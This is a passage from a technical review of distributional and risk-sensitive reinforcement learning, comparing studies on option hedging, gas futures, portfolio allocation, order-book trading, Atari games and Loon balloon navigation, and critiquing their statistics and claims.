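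The second test used a critic to choose trades in the problem with whole lots, at ten dates under Brownian motion. The critic had learned the results of the rounded delta hedge. At each date, the planner goes through four steps:

1. It lists the thirteen permitted positions, from −0.1 to 1.1 shares.
2. For each position, it considers 31 possible share prices at the next date, weighted by their probabilities.
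3. It looks up the critic's return distribution for each price and adds the P&L so far.
4. It applies the chosen risk measure and trades to the position with the best score.

| Risk measure | Rounded delta hedge | Planner | Reference | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, λ = 5 | −3.03 | −2.59 | −2.57 | 95% |
| Entropic, λ = 10 | −3.05 | −2.73 | −2.67 | 84% |
| Entropic, λ = 25 | −3.08 | −2.84 | −2.78 | 81% |
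| Entropic, λ = 50 | −3.15 | −2.96 | −2.91 | 79% |
| CVaR at 10% | −4.35 | −4.07 | −4.02 | 86% |
| CVaR at 50% | – | – | – | 28% |

Under the entropic utility, the planner trades between 0.5 and 2.4 times per path, close to the best hedge, whereas the delta hedge it learned from trades seven times. A critic can be good enough for planning even if its values are wrong, because the planner only has to rank the positions, and an error that is the same for all of them does not change the ranking.

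CVaR is harder because it needs a threshold. The planner first sets the threshold to a quantile of the delta hedge's P&L. If the critic is exact, the planned hedge is then at least as good as the delta hedge. Cherrat and colleagues moved the threshold after each pass to match the planned hedge, but the critic still described the old hedge, so this guarantee no longer applied. At α = 10%, the planner still closed 86% of the gap after three passes. At α = 50%, further passes made the result worse, and after eight the planner had closed only 3% of the gap.

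The planner also needs the probabilities of the next day's prices, which a simulator can supply but a real market does not. Cherrat and colleagues did not compare the planner with trained policies on the same problem. The network of Murray and colleagues would be a natural alternative for a trading desk that only wants to vary λ, but no experiment here compares it with the planner.

### What the critic earned

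Direct optimisation by policy search is the better-supported choice when the risk measure is fixed in advance and the simulator is differentiable. It needs no critic, came closest to the reference in most of the comparisons, and was the only method to cope with jumps at λ = 50 without altered sampling. It is unclear how much the distribution contributes to the actor-critic method's good results, because an ordinary critic could predict the average shortfall directly if the threshold were fixed. An ordinary critic would have to relearn its values whenever the threshold moved. A distributional critic avoids this, but Cherrat and colleagues did not measure how much it saves.

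They also tried a method similar to D4PG-QR, in which the actor follows the slope of the critic's predictions with respect to the trade. In two markets, it closed only 52 to 67% of the gap between the delta hedge and the reference under the entropic utility. It failed at low trading costs, with whole lots, and in the market with jumps. Distributional Q-learning, which picks the action with the best predicted score, also failed in the market with jumps. One trade changes the P&L by about as much as one price move, while the critic's predictions vary with all the price moves still to come. A critic can therefore predict returns fairly well and still be wrong about the effect of a trade.

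This does not contradict the results of Cao and colleagues. Their problem has no known best hedge, and an agent that closed only half of the gap could still beat every fixed rule in their table. They found that quantiles worked better than the fixed atoms of the original D4PG for VaR and CVaR, and equally well for the mean and standard deviation. This supports quantile critics over fixed-atom critics, but it does not show that distributional critics are better than direct optimisation.

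All these experiments use simulated prices, and the most careful one tests a single option with small networks and three training runs per setting. With several options and hedging instruments, the grid becomes too large to calculate a reference, so a developer could no longer tell how far a learned hedge is from the best one.

Using real prices also limits the number of paths available for training. When Cherrat and colleagues trained policy search on a fixed set of 1,024 simulated paths, its gap on new paths was 0.9% for CVaR at 50%, 3.4% at 10% and 4.3% at 2%. With 16,384 paths, the gaps fell to 0.2%, 1.8% and 2.0%. Even the smaller set is equivalent to 84 years of non-overlapping 30-day periods, and all its paths come from one unchanging price model.

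## Trading futures, portfolios and energy: experiments on market data

The best policy for real market data is unknown, so researchers compare agents with each other and with simple rules over a few months or years. In such a short test, luck can easily hide or create a difference between two agents, and very few large losses occur.

### Dutch gas futures

Hêche and colleagues trained their agents on gas futures from the Dutch Title Transfer Facility, which accounted for 79% of European gas trading in 2019. The data cover 2017 to 2022 and come from Predictive Layer, a Swiss company that supplies energy trading strategies. The agents trade only the contract closest to expiry and switch to the next one seven days before it expires.

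The 1,141 daily features include past prices, other commodities, the weather in European cities and the amount of gas in storage. Principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated variables with a few combinations of them, reduces these to 75. Hêche and colleagues chose that number because DQN, the ordinary agent, performed best with it, so any bias from this choice would favour DQN.

The agents trade up to ten contracts in five-day episodes and receive the volatility-scaled reward described earlier. Hêche and colleagues first tried plain P&L as the reward, but DQN performed poorly with it. They think the scaling helps mainly as normalisation, since it did not make the agents more cautious.

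The tests use four windows of 90 calendar days, each with its own training period. They compare the distributional agents with DQN, three DQN variants and Extra-Trees, a set of randomised decision trees that predicts whether the price will rise or fall. The table shows the P&L in each window, excluding transaction costs. P&L is the number of contracts held times the price change in euros per megawatt-hour.

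| Agent | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 460 | 267 | 899 | 1,028 | 663.6 |
| C51 | 1,287 | 51 | 762 | 1,427 | 881.9 |
| QR-DQN | 1,612 | 240 | 765 | 108 | 681.1 |
| IQN | 1,308 | 568 | 464 | 325 | 666.2 |
| Extra-Trees | 65 | 401 | 759 | 269 | 373.5 |
| Average of DQN and its three variants | 833 | 277 | 575 | 793 | 619.4 |
| Average of the three distributional agents | 1,402 | 286 | 664 | 620 | 743.1 |

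The results are compatible with no true difference between C51 and DQN, although Hêche and colleagues conclude that distributional agents significantly outperform ordinary ones, with C51 ahead by more than 32%. C51 beats DQN in only two of the four windows, and its average lead of 218 has a standard error of about 245. If the lead keeps varying this much between windows, it would take about 20 windows, or five years of test data, for an average lead of 218 to be twice its standard error. QR-DQN and IQN lead DQN by only 17 and 3, with standard errors of about 430 and 350.

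As a group, the three distributional agents earned 20% more than the four ordinary ones, but this lead came entirely from the first window. In the other three windows, they earned 25 less on average. Without the first window, C51's lead over DQN shrank to 15. Two of the DQN variants also earned almost 1,300 in that window, so an agent did not need a return distribution to do well there.

Hêche and colleagues report one result per agent in each window and mention no repeated training runs, so readers cannot tell how much of the variation comes from the market and how much from the random start of training. A few large price moves also strongly influence the results. Extra-Trees predicted the direction correctly on only 45%, 49%, 53% and 38% of days in the four windows, yet it made money in all of them. Hêche and colleagues point out that predicting the large moves matters more than being right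 often.

Transaction costs could change the ranking. A window contains about 13 episodes, so an agent that builds up ten contracts and closes them in every episode trades about 260 contracts per window. A cost of 0.10 per contract, in the units of the table, would reduce its P&L by about 26, and a cost of 1 by about 260. The effect on C51's lead depends on how much more or less it trades than DQN, which Hêche and colleagues do not report.

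### Does a smaller α make the gas agents cautious?

Hêche and colleagues also trained versions of C51, QR-DQN and IQN that maximise CVaR at levels from 90% down to 10%. These agents follow the per-state rule, so they do not maximise the CVaR of the whole episode. To measure caution, Hêche and colleagues counted risky days, on which an agent held at least seven contracts, long or short, while recent volatility was above a threshold. They divided this count by the number of risky days for an agent that always takes the largest permitted position.

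| α | C51: P&L | C51: risky days | QR-DQN: P&L | QR-DQN: risky days | IQN: P&L | IQN: risky days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (mean) | 881.9 | 43% | 681.1 | 50% | 666.2 | 61% |
| 90% | 595.5 | 36% | 751.8 | 57% | 757.1 | 58% |
| 70% | 776.6 | 32% | 873.5 | 67% | 683.9 | 45% |
| 50% | 398.0 | 22% | 687.7 | 67% | 357.1 | 32% |
| 30% | 241.5 | 35% | 933.9 | 60% | 266.2 | 13% |
| 10% | 143.1 | 14% | 671.4 | 64% | 209.2 | 21% |

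Lowering α mostly reduced risky days for C51 and IQN, but it also cut profit heavily. The CVaR versions of QR-DQN all took more risky positions than the version that maximises the mean. QR-DQN at α = 30% had the highest average P&L in the study, although it should have been among the more cautious agents. Hêche and colleagues suggest that training on CVaR may make QR-DQN and IQN more robust to changes in the market. But QR-DQN at α = 70% beat the mean-maximising version by 192, with a standard error of about 210.

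The percentages are based on small counts. In the second window they are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests they were calculated from only 15 days, so a single day changes the figure by almost seven percentage points. Results also differ widely between windows, which the averages don't show. IQN at α = 10% made exactly zero in three windows, where it almost certainly did not trade, but in the first window its risky-day share was 86%, the highest of any agent.

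Fewer risky days did not guarantee smaller losses. C51 at α = 10% lost 470 in the fourth window, the worst result in the study, although only 3% of its days there were risky. An agent can also lose a lot on days the count leaves out, such as when it holds six contracts, or ten contracts after a calm period.

Simply holding smaller positions would have done better by the study's own measure. If a trader copied the risk-neutral C51 agent but held only 60% of each position, and the market allowed fractions of a contract, the largest position would be six contracts. There would then be no risky days, and the average P&L would be 60% of 881.9, or 529. The CVaR versions of C51 and IQN with risky-day shares below 30% earned between 143 and 398. Prioritized DQN, an ordinary agent that replays its most surprising experiences more often, earned 656 with a risky-day share of 27% and no adjustment for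 risk.

Another reason the CVaR agents are hard to compare with the plain ones is that the CVaR versions of C51 have an extra network layer, learn from 8 samples at a time instead of 32, and use twice the learning rate. At α = 90%, the objective is close to the mean, yet the average P&L is a third lower than that of plain C51. These differences or chance may explain much of that drop. Hêche and colleagues tuned the CVaR agents at α = 70% and reused the settings at the other levels, which may have put the most cautious agents at a disadvantage.

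The study does not report the CVaR of the agents' profits, which would directly test whether the agents achieve their purpose. Even that test would have been weak, because the four windows contain only about 52 episodes, so CVaR at 10% would depend on the worst five.

### Dividing money among funds and shares

A portfolio agent decides how to divide its wealth among several assets. Harnpadungkij, Chaisangmongkon and Phunchongharn applied distributional reinforcement learning to this problem in 2019. In *Risk-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization*, Lwele, Emmanuel and Sitali (2025) describe their method as a version of DDPG that accounts for risk during training. D4PG developed from DDPG, which is an actor-critic method for continuous actions.

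In *Risk-sensitive policies for portfolio management*, Wang and Ku (2022) compared DDPG with two risk-averse versions. Their distributional DDPG has a critic that predicts the mean and variance of a normal return distribution. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws a random tail level α and feeds it to both the actor and the critic, so one agent learns policies for all levels. The actor improves the CVaR of the return from the current state, as the per-state rule does.

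The hierarchical DDPG is risk-sensitive but not distributional. A "worker" policy proposes a portfolio that maximises profit. The program then estimates its CVaR from the average and covariance of recent price changes. If the CVaR exceeds a limit C, a "manager" policy changes the portfolio to reduce the risk.

As printed, the formula for the distributional agent does not calculate CVaR at level α. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the correct and the printed versions are

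$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mu-\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma,\qquad \text{printed: }\ \mu-\frac{\varphi(\alpha)}{\Phi(\alpha)}\,\sigma$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function. The printed version equals CVaR at level Φ(α). If the program follows it, an agent labelled 5% in fact maximises CVaR at 52%, and one labelled 50% maximises it at 69%. Even the most cautious agent would then subtract only 0.77 standard deviations from the mean, instead of 2.06. Wang and Ku use the correct formula for the hierarchical agent.

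They tested the agents on two sets of assets with daily prices from January 2010 to July 2020. One set is four exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like stocks) covering the United States, Europe, China and Germany. The other is four US stocks, Amazon, Chevron, the cruise operator Carnival and Southwest Airlines. The agents trained on the first 80% of the data. The remaining two years or so include the crash of March 2020. Trading costs 0.25% of the amount traded, and short selling is not allowed. The table shows the results for agents that observe ten days of prices.

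| Agent | Funds: total gain | Funds: largest fall | Funds: Sharpe ratio | Stocks: total gain | Stocks: largest fall | Stocks: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 10.5% | 13.6% | 0.36 | 15.3% | 15.7% | 0.39 |
| Distributional, α = 5% | 0% | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | – |
| Distributional, α = 15% | 4.2% | 6.9% | 0.21 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.25 |
| Distributional, α = 30% | 10.3% | 9.7% | 0.34 | 9.5% | 13.6% | 0.30 |
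| Distributional, α = 50% | 11.7% | 13.6% | 0.35 | 27.2% | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Hierarchical, C = 5% | 15.1% | 10.1% | 0.69 | 30.7% | 8.3% | 0.76 |
| Hierarchical, C = 8% | 17.3% | 11.7% | 0.77 | 12.1% | 12.0% | 0.38 |
| Hierarchical, C = 13% | 16.0% | 13.0% | 0.58 | 28.2% | 14.2% | 0.63 |

Here α does control how cautious the agent is. The distributional agent labelled 5% holds only cash, as did many of the CVaR agents of Lestia and colleagues. Higher levels of α bring larger gains and larger falls. On the funds, the agent at α = 30% makes nearly the same gain as DDPG, and its largest fall is almost a third smaller.

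Wang and Ku conclude that both cautious agents outperform DDPG, but the Sharpe ratios only partly support this. They repeated the tests with 5, 20 and 25 days of prices. On the funds, the distributional agent has a lower Sharpe ratio than DDPG at every α, except that with 20 days of prices its ratio is 0.001 higher at α = 30% and 50%. On the stocks, the mildly cautious agent, labelled 50%, has a higher Sharpe ratio than DDPG with every amount of price data, while the more cautious one, labelled 15%, always has a lower ratio.

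The hierarchical agent does better in the table, but its results are unstable across settings. With a limit of 8% and 20 days of prices, it gained 2.7% on the funds, compared with 12.9% for DDPG. With 25 days, it lost 0.3%, while DDPG gained 14.7%. A developer choosing the limit and the number of days in advance could easily have picked one of these combinations.

The largest fall probably understates what an investor would have lost. Wang and Ku call it a maximum drawdown, the largest drop from a peak to a later low, but their formula compares only two consecutive periods. By their own figure, the S&P 500 lost about 29% during the crash. An agent mostly invested in shares is unlikely to have lost only 13.6% from peak to trough, although that is a plausible loss for a single day in March 2020. If the published figures are one-day losses, the apparent protection does not cover a decline lasting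 several weeks. The results do not include the CVaR of either agent's profits over the test period.

### Equal weights are hard to beat

Splitting money equally among all assets requires no forecasts, but it beat every learned policy in the offline test from *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*.

Noguer i Alonso found something similar in a backtest with 25 stocks from the Dow Jones index. Equal weights had a higher Sharpe ratio than every distributional method, before and after trading costs. Two other simple approaches did too. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage pulls noisy estimates of how stocks move together towards a simpler pattern, and the Black–Litterman model without investor views starts from the average price changes implied by the market portfolio.

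That work uses "distributional" broadly to include Bayesian methods and methods that guard against errors in the estimated distribution, so its result is a warning about estimating distributions from limited market data rather than a direct test of reinforcement learning. Noguer i Alonso therefore limits the practical claim to lower turnover and to setting the degree of protection without extra validation data.

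Halperin and Itkin (2026), in *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, did beat equal weights, but they gave their agent information that no real trader has. The agent trades 14 exchange-traded funds, including funds for shares, bonds, gold and oil, with daily data from 2019 to 2025. Each day it receives a signal made from the next day's actual price changes plus random noise:

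$$z=\sqrt{q}\;\frac{\text{next price change}}{\text{its standard deviation}}+\sqrt{1-q}\;\varepsilon$$

Here ε is standard normal noise, and q sets the share of the variation in price changes that the signal should explain. Halperin and Itkin point out that real forecasts of daily price changes rarely explain even 1%. They used the artificial signal to measure how well the agent turns information of known quality into profit after costs.

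The agent learns from recorded trades. Its state includes the costs and gains accumulated so far, much like the enlarged state. The agent tries to finish each episode close to a profit target of about 10% a year, and the objective penalises results above the target as much as results below it. The network predicts one value for each state rather than a distribution, although Halperin and Itkin call the approach distributional.

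| Episode length | q | Variation explained in the test | Sharpe ratio: agent | Sharpe ratio: equal weights | Turnover: agent | Turnover: equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days | 10% | 5.0% | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 31 days | 20% | 11.5% | 1.49 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| 63 days | 20% | 11.7% | 0.53 | 0.13 | 2.27 | 0.38 |

Turnover is the value of all trades in an episode divided by the initial value of the portfolio. With the weaker signal, the agent's Sharpe ratio is only 0.05 higher than that of equal weights, even though the signal explains about five times as much as a very good real forecast would. The agent gains less per year than equal weights, 9.0% compared with 10.9%, so its higher Sharpe ratio comes from lower volatility.

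Trading costs partly explain why so much information has so little effect. Halperin and Itkin estimate that a trader with the stronger signal and no costs could reach a ratio of about 16, whereas the agent achieved 1.49. In their model, costs grow with the square of the trade size, so trading fully on the signal every day would be too expensive.

The test periods are also short. The 120 episodes of 63 days start on consecutive days and together cover only 183 trading days, too few for three non-overlapping episodes. Training the agent with ten random seeds gave almost identical Sharpe ratios, between 0.525 and 0.526. The training is therefore stable, but, as Halperin and Itkin note, this does not show that the advantage would persist in another period.

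Lwele and colleagues used realistic inputs and got a much weaker result. They chose 15 US stocks that had performed well between 2015 and 2024, then narrowed them down to five. Their agent uses PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They aimed to make it risk-aware, but it is not distributional, and its reward is the logarithm of portfolio value after trading costs, without a risk term.

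The trained agent gained 2.1% a year with a volatility of 16.3%, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.13. Lwele and colleagues compare this with a ratio of 1.41 "before training", from an expected gain of 51.1% and a volatility of 34.9%. The comparison is unfair to the agent because the earlier ratio is an expected result calculated from past prices. They also seem to have subtracted a riskless rate of about 2% from the earlier gain but not from the later one. With the same deduction, the trained agent's ratio would be close to zero, even though the stocks were chosen with hindsight. Lwele and colleagues suggest overfitting and an excessive preference for low-risk portfolios as possible causes of the poor result.

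### Trading inside the order book

Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, trained agents that act every second, rather than once a day like the agents described so far. A simulator replays real trading data for a single stock. The agent observes its holdings and the imbalance between buy and sell orders, then places an order to buy or sell at one of six price distances, or does nothing. Its reward is the change in the value of its portfolio.

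These agents are risk-sensitive but not distributional, because they store one number for each state and action. Ordinary Q-learning changes the old estimate in proportion to the error δ, which is the new target minus the old estimate. Gao and colleagues instead change it in proportion to 1 − e^(−λδ). With λ at 1, an error of +1 raises the estimate by 0.63 times the learning rate, while an error of −1 lowers it by 1.72 times the learning rate, almost three times as much. The estimates settle at the solution of the entropic recursion, with future values discounted. Because λ is constant, the agent maximises the exponential utility of the total discounted reward only when γ is 1. With a smaller γ, it maximises a nested objective, although Gao and colleagues state that it maximises the exponential utility.

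A second way to make an agent cautious is to penalize disagreement among its estimates. The algorithm RA2-Q trains several tables of estimates in parallel and subtracts a multiple of the variance between them when it chooses an action. Gao and colleagues treat this variance as an approximation of the true variance, but they also prove that all the tables converge to the same values. The penalty therefore disappears with enough training, even though the market remains just as random, because it measures uncertainty in the agent's estimates rather than the risk of the trade.

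In the main test, two learning agents trade in the same market, and each figure is based on 80 simulations. Their Sharpe ratio is 0.91 when both use the older risk-averse method, 1.03 when both use RA2-Q, and 2.22 when both use RA2.1-Q, which averages the tables during learning to reduce noise. RA2.1-Q also performs better when the two agents use different methods. Because every agent is risk-averse, the test does not measure whether risk aversion improves results. The gains come from more stable learning, and a risk-neutral agent might benefit from the same changes.

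Another algorithm, RA3-Q, trains against an opponent that tries to lower its profit and make it more variable. When Gao and colleagues added this opponent to the test market, RA3-Q had a Sharpe ratio of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for RA2-Q. RA3-Q had an advantage because it had already trained against that opponent. When they instead added traders who place random orders, the ratios were closer, at 1.07 for RA3-Q and 0.95 for RA2-Q. Gao and colleagues mention no trading costs and report no measure of large losses.

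### Market making, execution and electricity

Order execution means selling or buying a large amount by a deadline at a good price. Like an option seller, the trader cannot avoid risk by doing nothing. Suppose a trader must sell two blocks of shares. Selling both today costs 4, because large sales push the price down. Selling one today and the other tomorrow costs only 2, but tomorrow's price will be 5 higher or 5 lower with equal probability. The slower plan therefore ends at 3 or −7. Its mean of −2 is better than the −4 from selling both today, but its CVaR at 50% is −7, which is worse. A trader who maximises this CVaR sells both blocks today. According to Hêche and colleagues, DQN is one of the most popular algorithms for execution. It maximises the mean, so it would choose the slower plan.

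Caution has the opposite effect on a battery operator, who buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it later. Suppose the operator can buy for 40 now and sell later for 30 or 70 with equal probability. The average profit is 10, but the CVaR at 50% is −10, so a cautious operator leaves the battery idle. If the battery is already full, a cautious operator would rather sell at once than wait for an uncertain higher price. Counting trades or large positions, as the gas study does, would therefore be a poor way to measure caution in either task.

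The wind-farm controller in *Every minute counts* faces a similar risk from the imbalance price, which applies when output deviates from the schedule. The controller can only adjust how much of the available power the farm produces. It cannot remove the risk by closing its position, as a gas trader can, because it does not control the wind.

A market maker offers to buy and sell at all times and earns the difference between the two prices. It cannot fully choose its position, because customers decide when to trade. A cautious market maker must therefore either set prices that attract trades that reduce its holdings or pay for a hedge. The agents in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* face this problem with S&P 500 options. Their 99 quantiles describe the far tail of the return distribution only roughly.

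### The market studies compared

The table lists the trading studies on real prices. Of these, only the offline test from *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic* includes the CVaR of profits in its results.

| Study and market | Method | Objective | Costs included | Tail result reported | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hêche and colleagues: Dutch gas futures | C51, QR-DQN and IQN (distributional) | Mean, or CVaR by the per-state rule | No | No, only a count of risky days | C51 ahead of DQN by 218, with a standard error of about 245 |
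| Wang and Ku: four funds, four US stocks | DDPG with a normal critic (distributional) | CVaR by the per-state rule, with a faulty formula as printed | 0.25% | Largest fall, probably over one day | Smaller falls at low α; higher Sharpe ratio than DDPG mainly on the stocks at α = 50% |
| Wang and Ku: the same assets | Hierarchical DDPG (risk-sensitive only) | Profit, with a limit on portfolio CVaR | 0.25% | Largest fall, probably over one day | Sharpe ratio of up to 0.77 on the funds, against 0.36 for DDPG, but unstable |
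| Halperin and Itkin: 14 funds | Continuous-time method with one value per state | Closeness to a profit target | Yes, with price impact | No | Sharpe ratio 0.05 to 0.42 above equal weights, with a signal made from future prices |
| Lwele and colleagues: five US stocks | PPO (not distributional) | Logarithm of portfolio value | Yes | No | None: Sharpe ratio of 0.13 |
| Gao and colleagues: one stock, replayed | Q-learning with several tables (risk-sensitive only) | Nested entropic utility | None mentioned | No | Sharpe ratio of 1.03 to 2.22, against 0.91 for an older risk-averse method |
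| *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic*: US stock fund, gold and cash | TD3BC-SRM (distributional) | CVaR of the whole period | 0.25% | CVaR at 20% | Better CVaR than without a risk measure, but worse than equal weights |

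## Evidence from games, vehicles and other settings outside markets

The market studies are too short to show whether learning a return distribution helps. Games and simulators allow far more repetition, so researchers can measure smaller differences. Most of the well-known agents in these settings learn a distribution but choose the action with the highest average return. Their results can show whether predicting a distribution improves learning, but not whether it prevents large losses.

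### Atari scores

Researchers usually compare Atari agents on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) collects the results of several agents on 55 games. Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN, including C51's return distribution.

| Agent | Learns a distribution | Mean | Median | Games above human level |
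|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | 221% | 79% | 24 |
| Prioritized DQN | No | 580% | 124% | 39 |
| C51 | Yes | 701% | 178% | 40 |
| QR-DQN | Yes | 902% | 193% | 41 |
| IQN | Yes | 1,112% | 218% | 39 |
| Rainbow | Yes | 1,213% | 227% | 42 |

A few games have a large effect on the mean. In the single-run scores that Dabney and colleagues list in the IQN paper, QR-DQN reaches 3,145% of the human level on Asterix and 4,194% on Assault. These two games contribute about 130 percentage points to its mean of 902%. On Asterix, an agent that used prioritized replay but did not learn a return distribution scored 4,520%, more than either QR-DQN or IQN. The distributional agents still clearly outperform DQN on the median, which is less sensitive to such games.

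These scores are now mainly of historical interest. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set in 2020. Some agents also overtook C51 without learning a distribution. One is M-DQN, a version of DQN that adds a term to the reward based on the probability of the chosen action. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) reports that M-DQN outperformed C51 and that adding the same term to IQN produced the best agent on the benchmark at the time.

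### When a distribution adds nothing

In a small problem, an agent that chooses actions by their average return gains nothing from learning the full distribution. Suppose an action's estimated return is −1 or 3 with equal probability, and the new target is 0 or 6 with equal probability. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary learning moves the average from 1 to 1.2. A distributional agent mixes 90% of the old distribution with 10% of the target, which also gives an average of 1.2. Two agents that start with the same averages therefore keep making the same choices.

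*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) proves that distributional learning can produce the same expected values as ordinary learning when agents store their estimates in a table. The result also covers C51's projection if the atoms span all possible returns, and one type of update for linear models. In a 12-by-12 maze, an ordinary and a distributional agent with the same random seed performed identically.

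Lyle and colleagues then compared simplified versions of DQN and C51 on two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed pendulum. With linear models, DQN learned faster, and the distributional agents' performance dropped more when the model had fewer features. With a two-layer neural network, C51 was generally ahead during training, although both reached the same final level on the pole task. Another distributional agent, which lacked C51's softmax and cross-entropy loss, did far worse on the pendulum. This suggests that C51's advantage depends on how its loss trains a neural network. They did not study quantile methods such as QR-DQN.

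A trader who uses a linear model and cares only about average profit has little reason to learn a distribution. With a neural network, learning one may help, but the benefit could come from the loss function rather than from the distribution itself.

### A better loss without the return distribution

In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) used C51's cross-entropy loss without learning the distribution of returns. Their preferred method, HL-Gauss, first calculates the same single-number target as DQN. It then spreads this number over about six neighbouring atoms in a bell curve and trains the network on the result with the cross-entropy loss. The developer sets a fixed width for the curve, so it does not represent the risk of the action.

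On 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss beat both DQN and C51. A network with a softmax output but DQN's squared-error loss did no better than DQN, so the output format alone does not explain the gain. Splitting the target between only two atoms did worse than squared error, so how the target is spread also matters. When Farebrother and colleagues trained agents on recorded play from 17 games, the ones using squared error got worse over long training, while those using HL-Gauss or C51 remained mostly stable.

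Two further tests help judge what this could mean for markets. Farebrother and colleagues added random noise to the rewards in the recorded data, and HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error as the noise grew. They also removed a source of randomness from the games, a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. According to the paper's text, the two methods then performed about equally well. The figure's caption contradicts this, but the main results, which include the repeated actions, support the text.

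Most of the gain also disappeared when the network only had to evaluate the recorded policy instead of improving on it. Classification thus seems to help with targets that shift as the policy improves. Changes in a market's behaviour after training are a different problem, and no choice of loss function can account for them in advance.

If this explanation is right, a trading agent that maximises average profit should benefit from a cross-entropy loss like C51's, whether or not it learns a return distribution. The gas-futures results fit this explanation, because C51, the only one of the three distributional agents with such a loss, had the largest lead over DQN. But that lead was smaller than its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

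HL-Gauss cannot replace a distributional critic for a trader who needs CVaR. In the earlier example of a long position with a calm or turbulent market tomorrow, the true CVaR at 20% is −3.1. HL-Gauss averages over everything that happens after tomorrow's state is known, so it has just two targets, 2.3 for a calm market and −0.4 for a turbulent one. Without the artificial smoothing, its CVaR would be −0.4. The method can therefore improve average profit while its CVaR estimate omits most of the risk.

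### Guarantees that depend on variance

Theoretical work since 2023 suggests that learning a distribution may itself have an advantage. This work bounds regret, the total amount by which an agent does worse than if it had followed the best policy from the start. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) proves regret bounds for distributional agents that are tighter when the lowest achievable loss is small and match the standard bounds in the worst case.

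*More Benefits of Being Distributional* (Wang, Oertell and colleagues, 2024) proves tighter bounds that scale with the variance of the return, both for agents that collect their own data and for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It also finds a practical benefit on real-world datasets, but only in problems with a single decision.

The proofs require a model that can represent every distribution the Bellman update produces. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this requirement may not be very restrictive, given how well distributional methods work in practice. It also describes a result by Pacchiano for single decisions, which gives the same type of bound with a model that only has to represent the averages correctly. At least in that setting, an algorithm can benefit from low variance without learning a distribution.

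In markets, a bound based on the variance may be much tighter than one based on the full range, for example when a position's P&L has a standard deviation of 1 but could fall to −20 or rise to 20. Yet the variance is still large compared with the average profit, and more efficient learning cannot remove this noise. A strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 earns an average of only about 0.06 of its daily standard deviation each day, and it takes four years for its average profit to reach two standard errors.

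Good average performance also doesn't guarantee that the learned tails are accurate, and Prasad's Breakout agent predicted risks that did not exist.

### Steering balloons

A quantile critic has controlled real balloons for weeks at a time. Alphabet's subsidiary Loon used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access until 2021. The balloons could control only their altitude, so staying within 50 km of a target meant finding heights where the wind blew in a useful direction. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that learned to do this using QR-DQN. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that its network had seven hidden layers of 600 units and used 51 quantiles.

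Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a balloon controller that learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, with nearly 3,000 flight hours, it kept balloons in range more often than StationSeeker, Loon's hand-designed controller, and used less power. Loon then adopted it for normal operations.

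An agent can look cautious without using a risk measure, as the balloon agent did. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL* (2020), a set of notes on the balloon research, gives the agent's objective as maximising the average discounted sum of rewards, with a reward of 1 for each step within range. StationSeeker headed straight for the centre and often overshot it, while the learned agent stayed near the edge of the area and moved less. Being closer to the centre brought no extra reward, but drifting out of range meant losing future rewards.

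Candido's account includes no comparison with an ordinary critic, so it is unclear whether the quantiles improved the controller. A later comparison suggests the quantiles were not essential. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the Loon agent with a planner that needs no training. The planner simulates the next 12 hours, differentiates through the simulator to improve its planned actions, and makes a new plan every 72 minutes. Both controllers received the same wind information. The table shows averages over 10,000 simulated two-day flights.

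| | Planner | Loon agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Battery safety violations | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Score on the Loon agent's own reward | 513 | 426 |
| Computing time per step | 0.131 seconds | 0.001 seconds |

The planner spent more time in range than the Loon agent. Pasetsky and colleagues could not tell whether the agent's network was too limited or had not been trained enough. Methods that differentiate through the simulator also did well in most of the hedging experiments.

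The planner's lead depends on reasonably good forecasts. It disappeared when Pasetsky and colleagues increased the wind noise to about three times its usual level. The planner treats its forecast as certain, so it makes precise plans for winds that may not occur. The Loon agent was more robust, possibly because its inputs limit extreme wind speeds. If so, the robustness comes from input scaling rather than from the return distribution.

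*The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) presents a public simulator in which the Loon agent observes both the predicted winds and a measure of how uncertain they are. A trading agent could use the uncertainty of a volatility forecast in the same way, even if it maximised average profit.

### Racing cars

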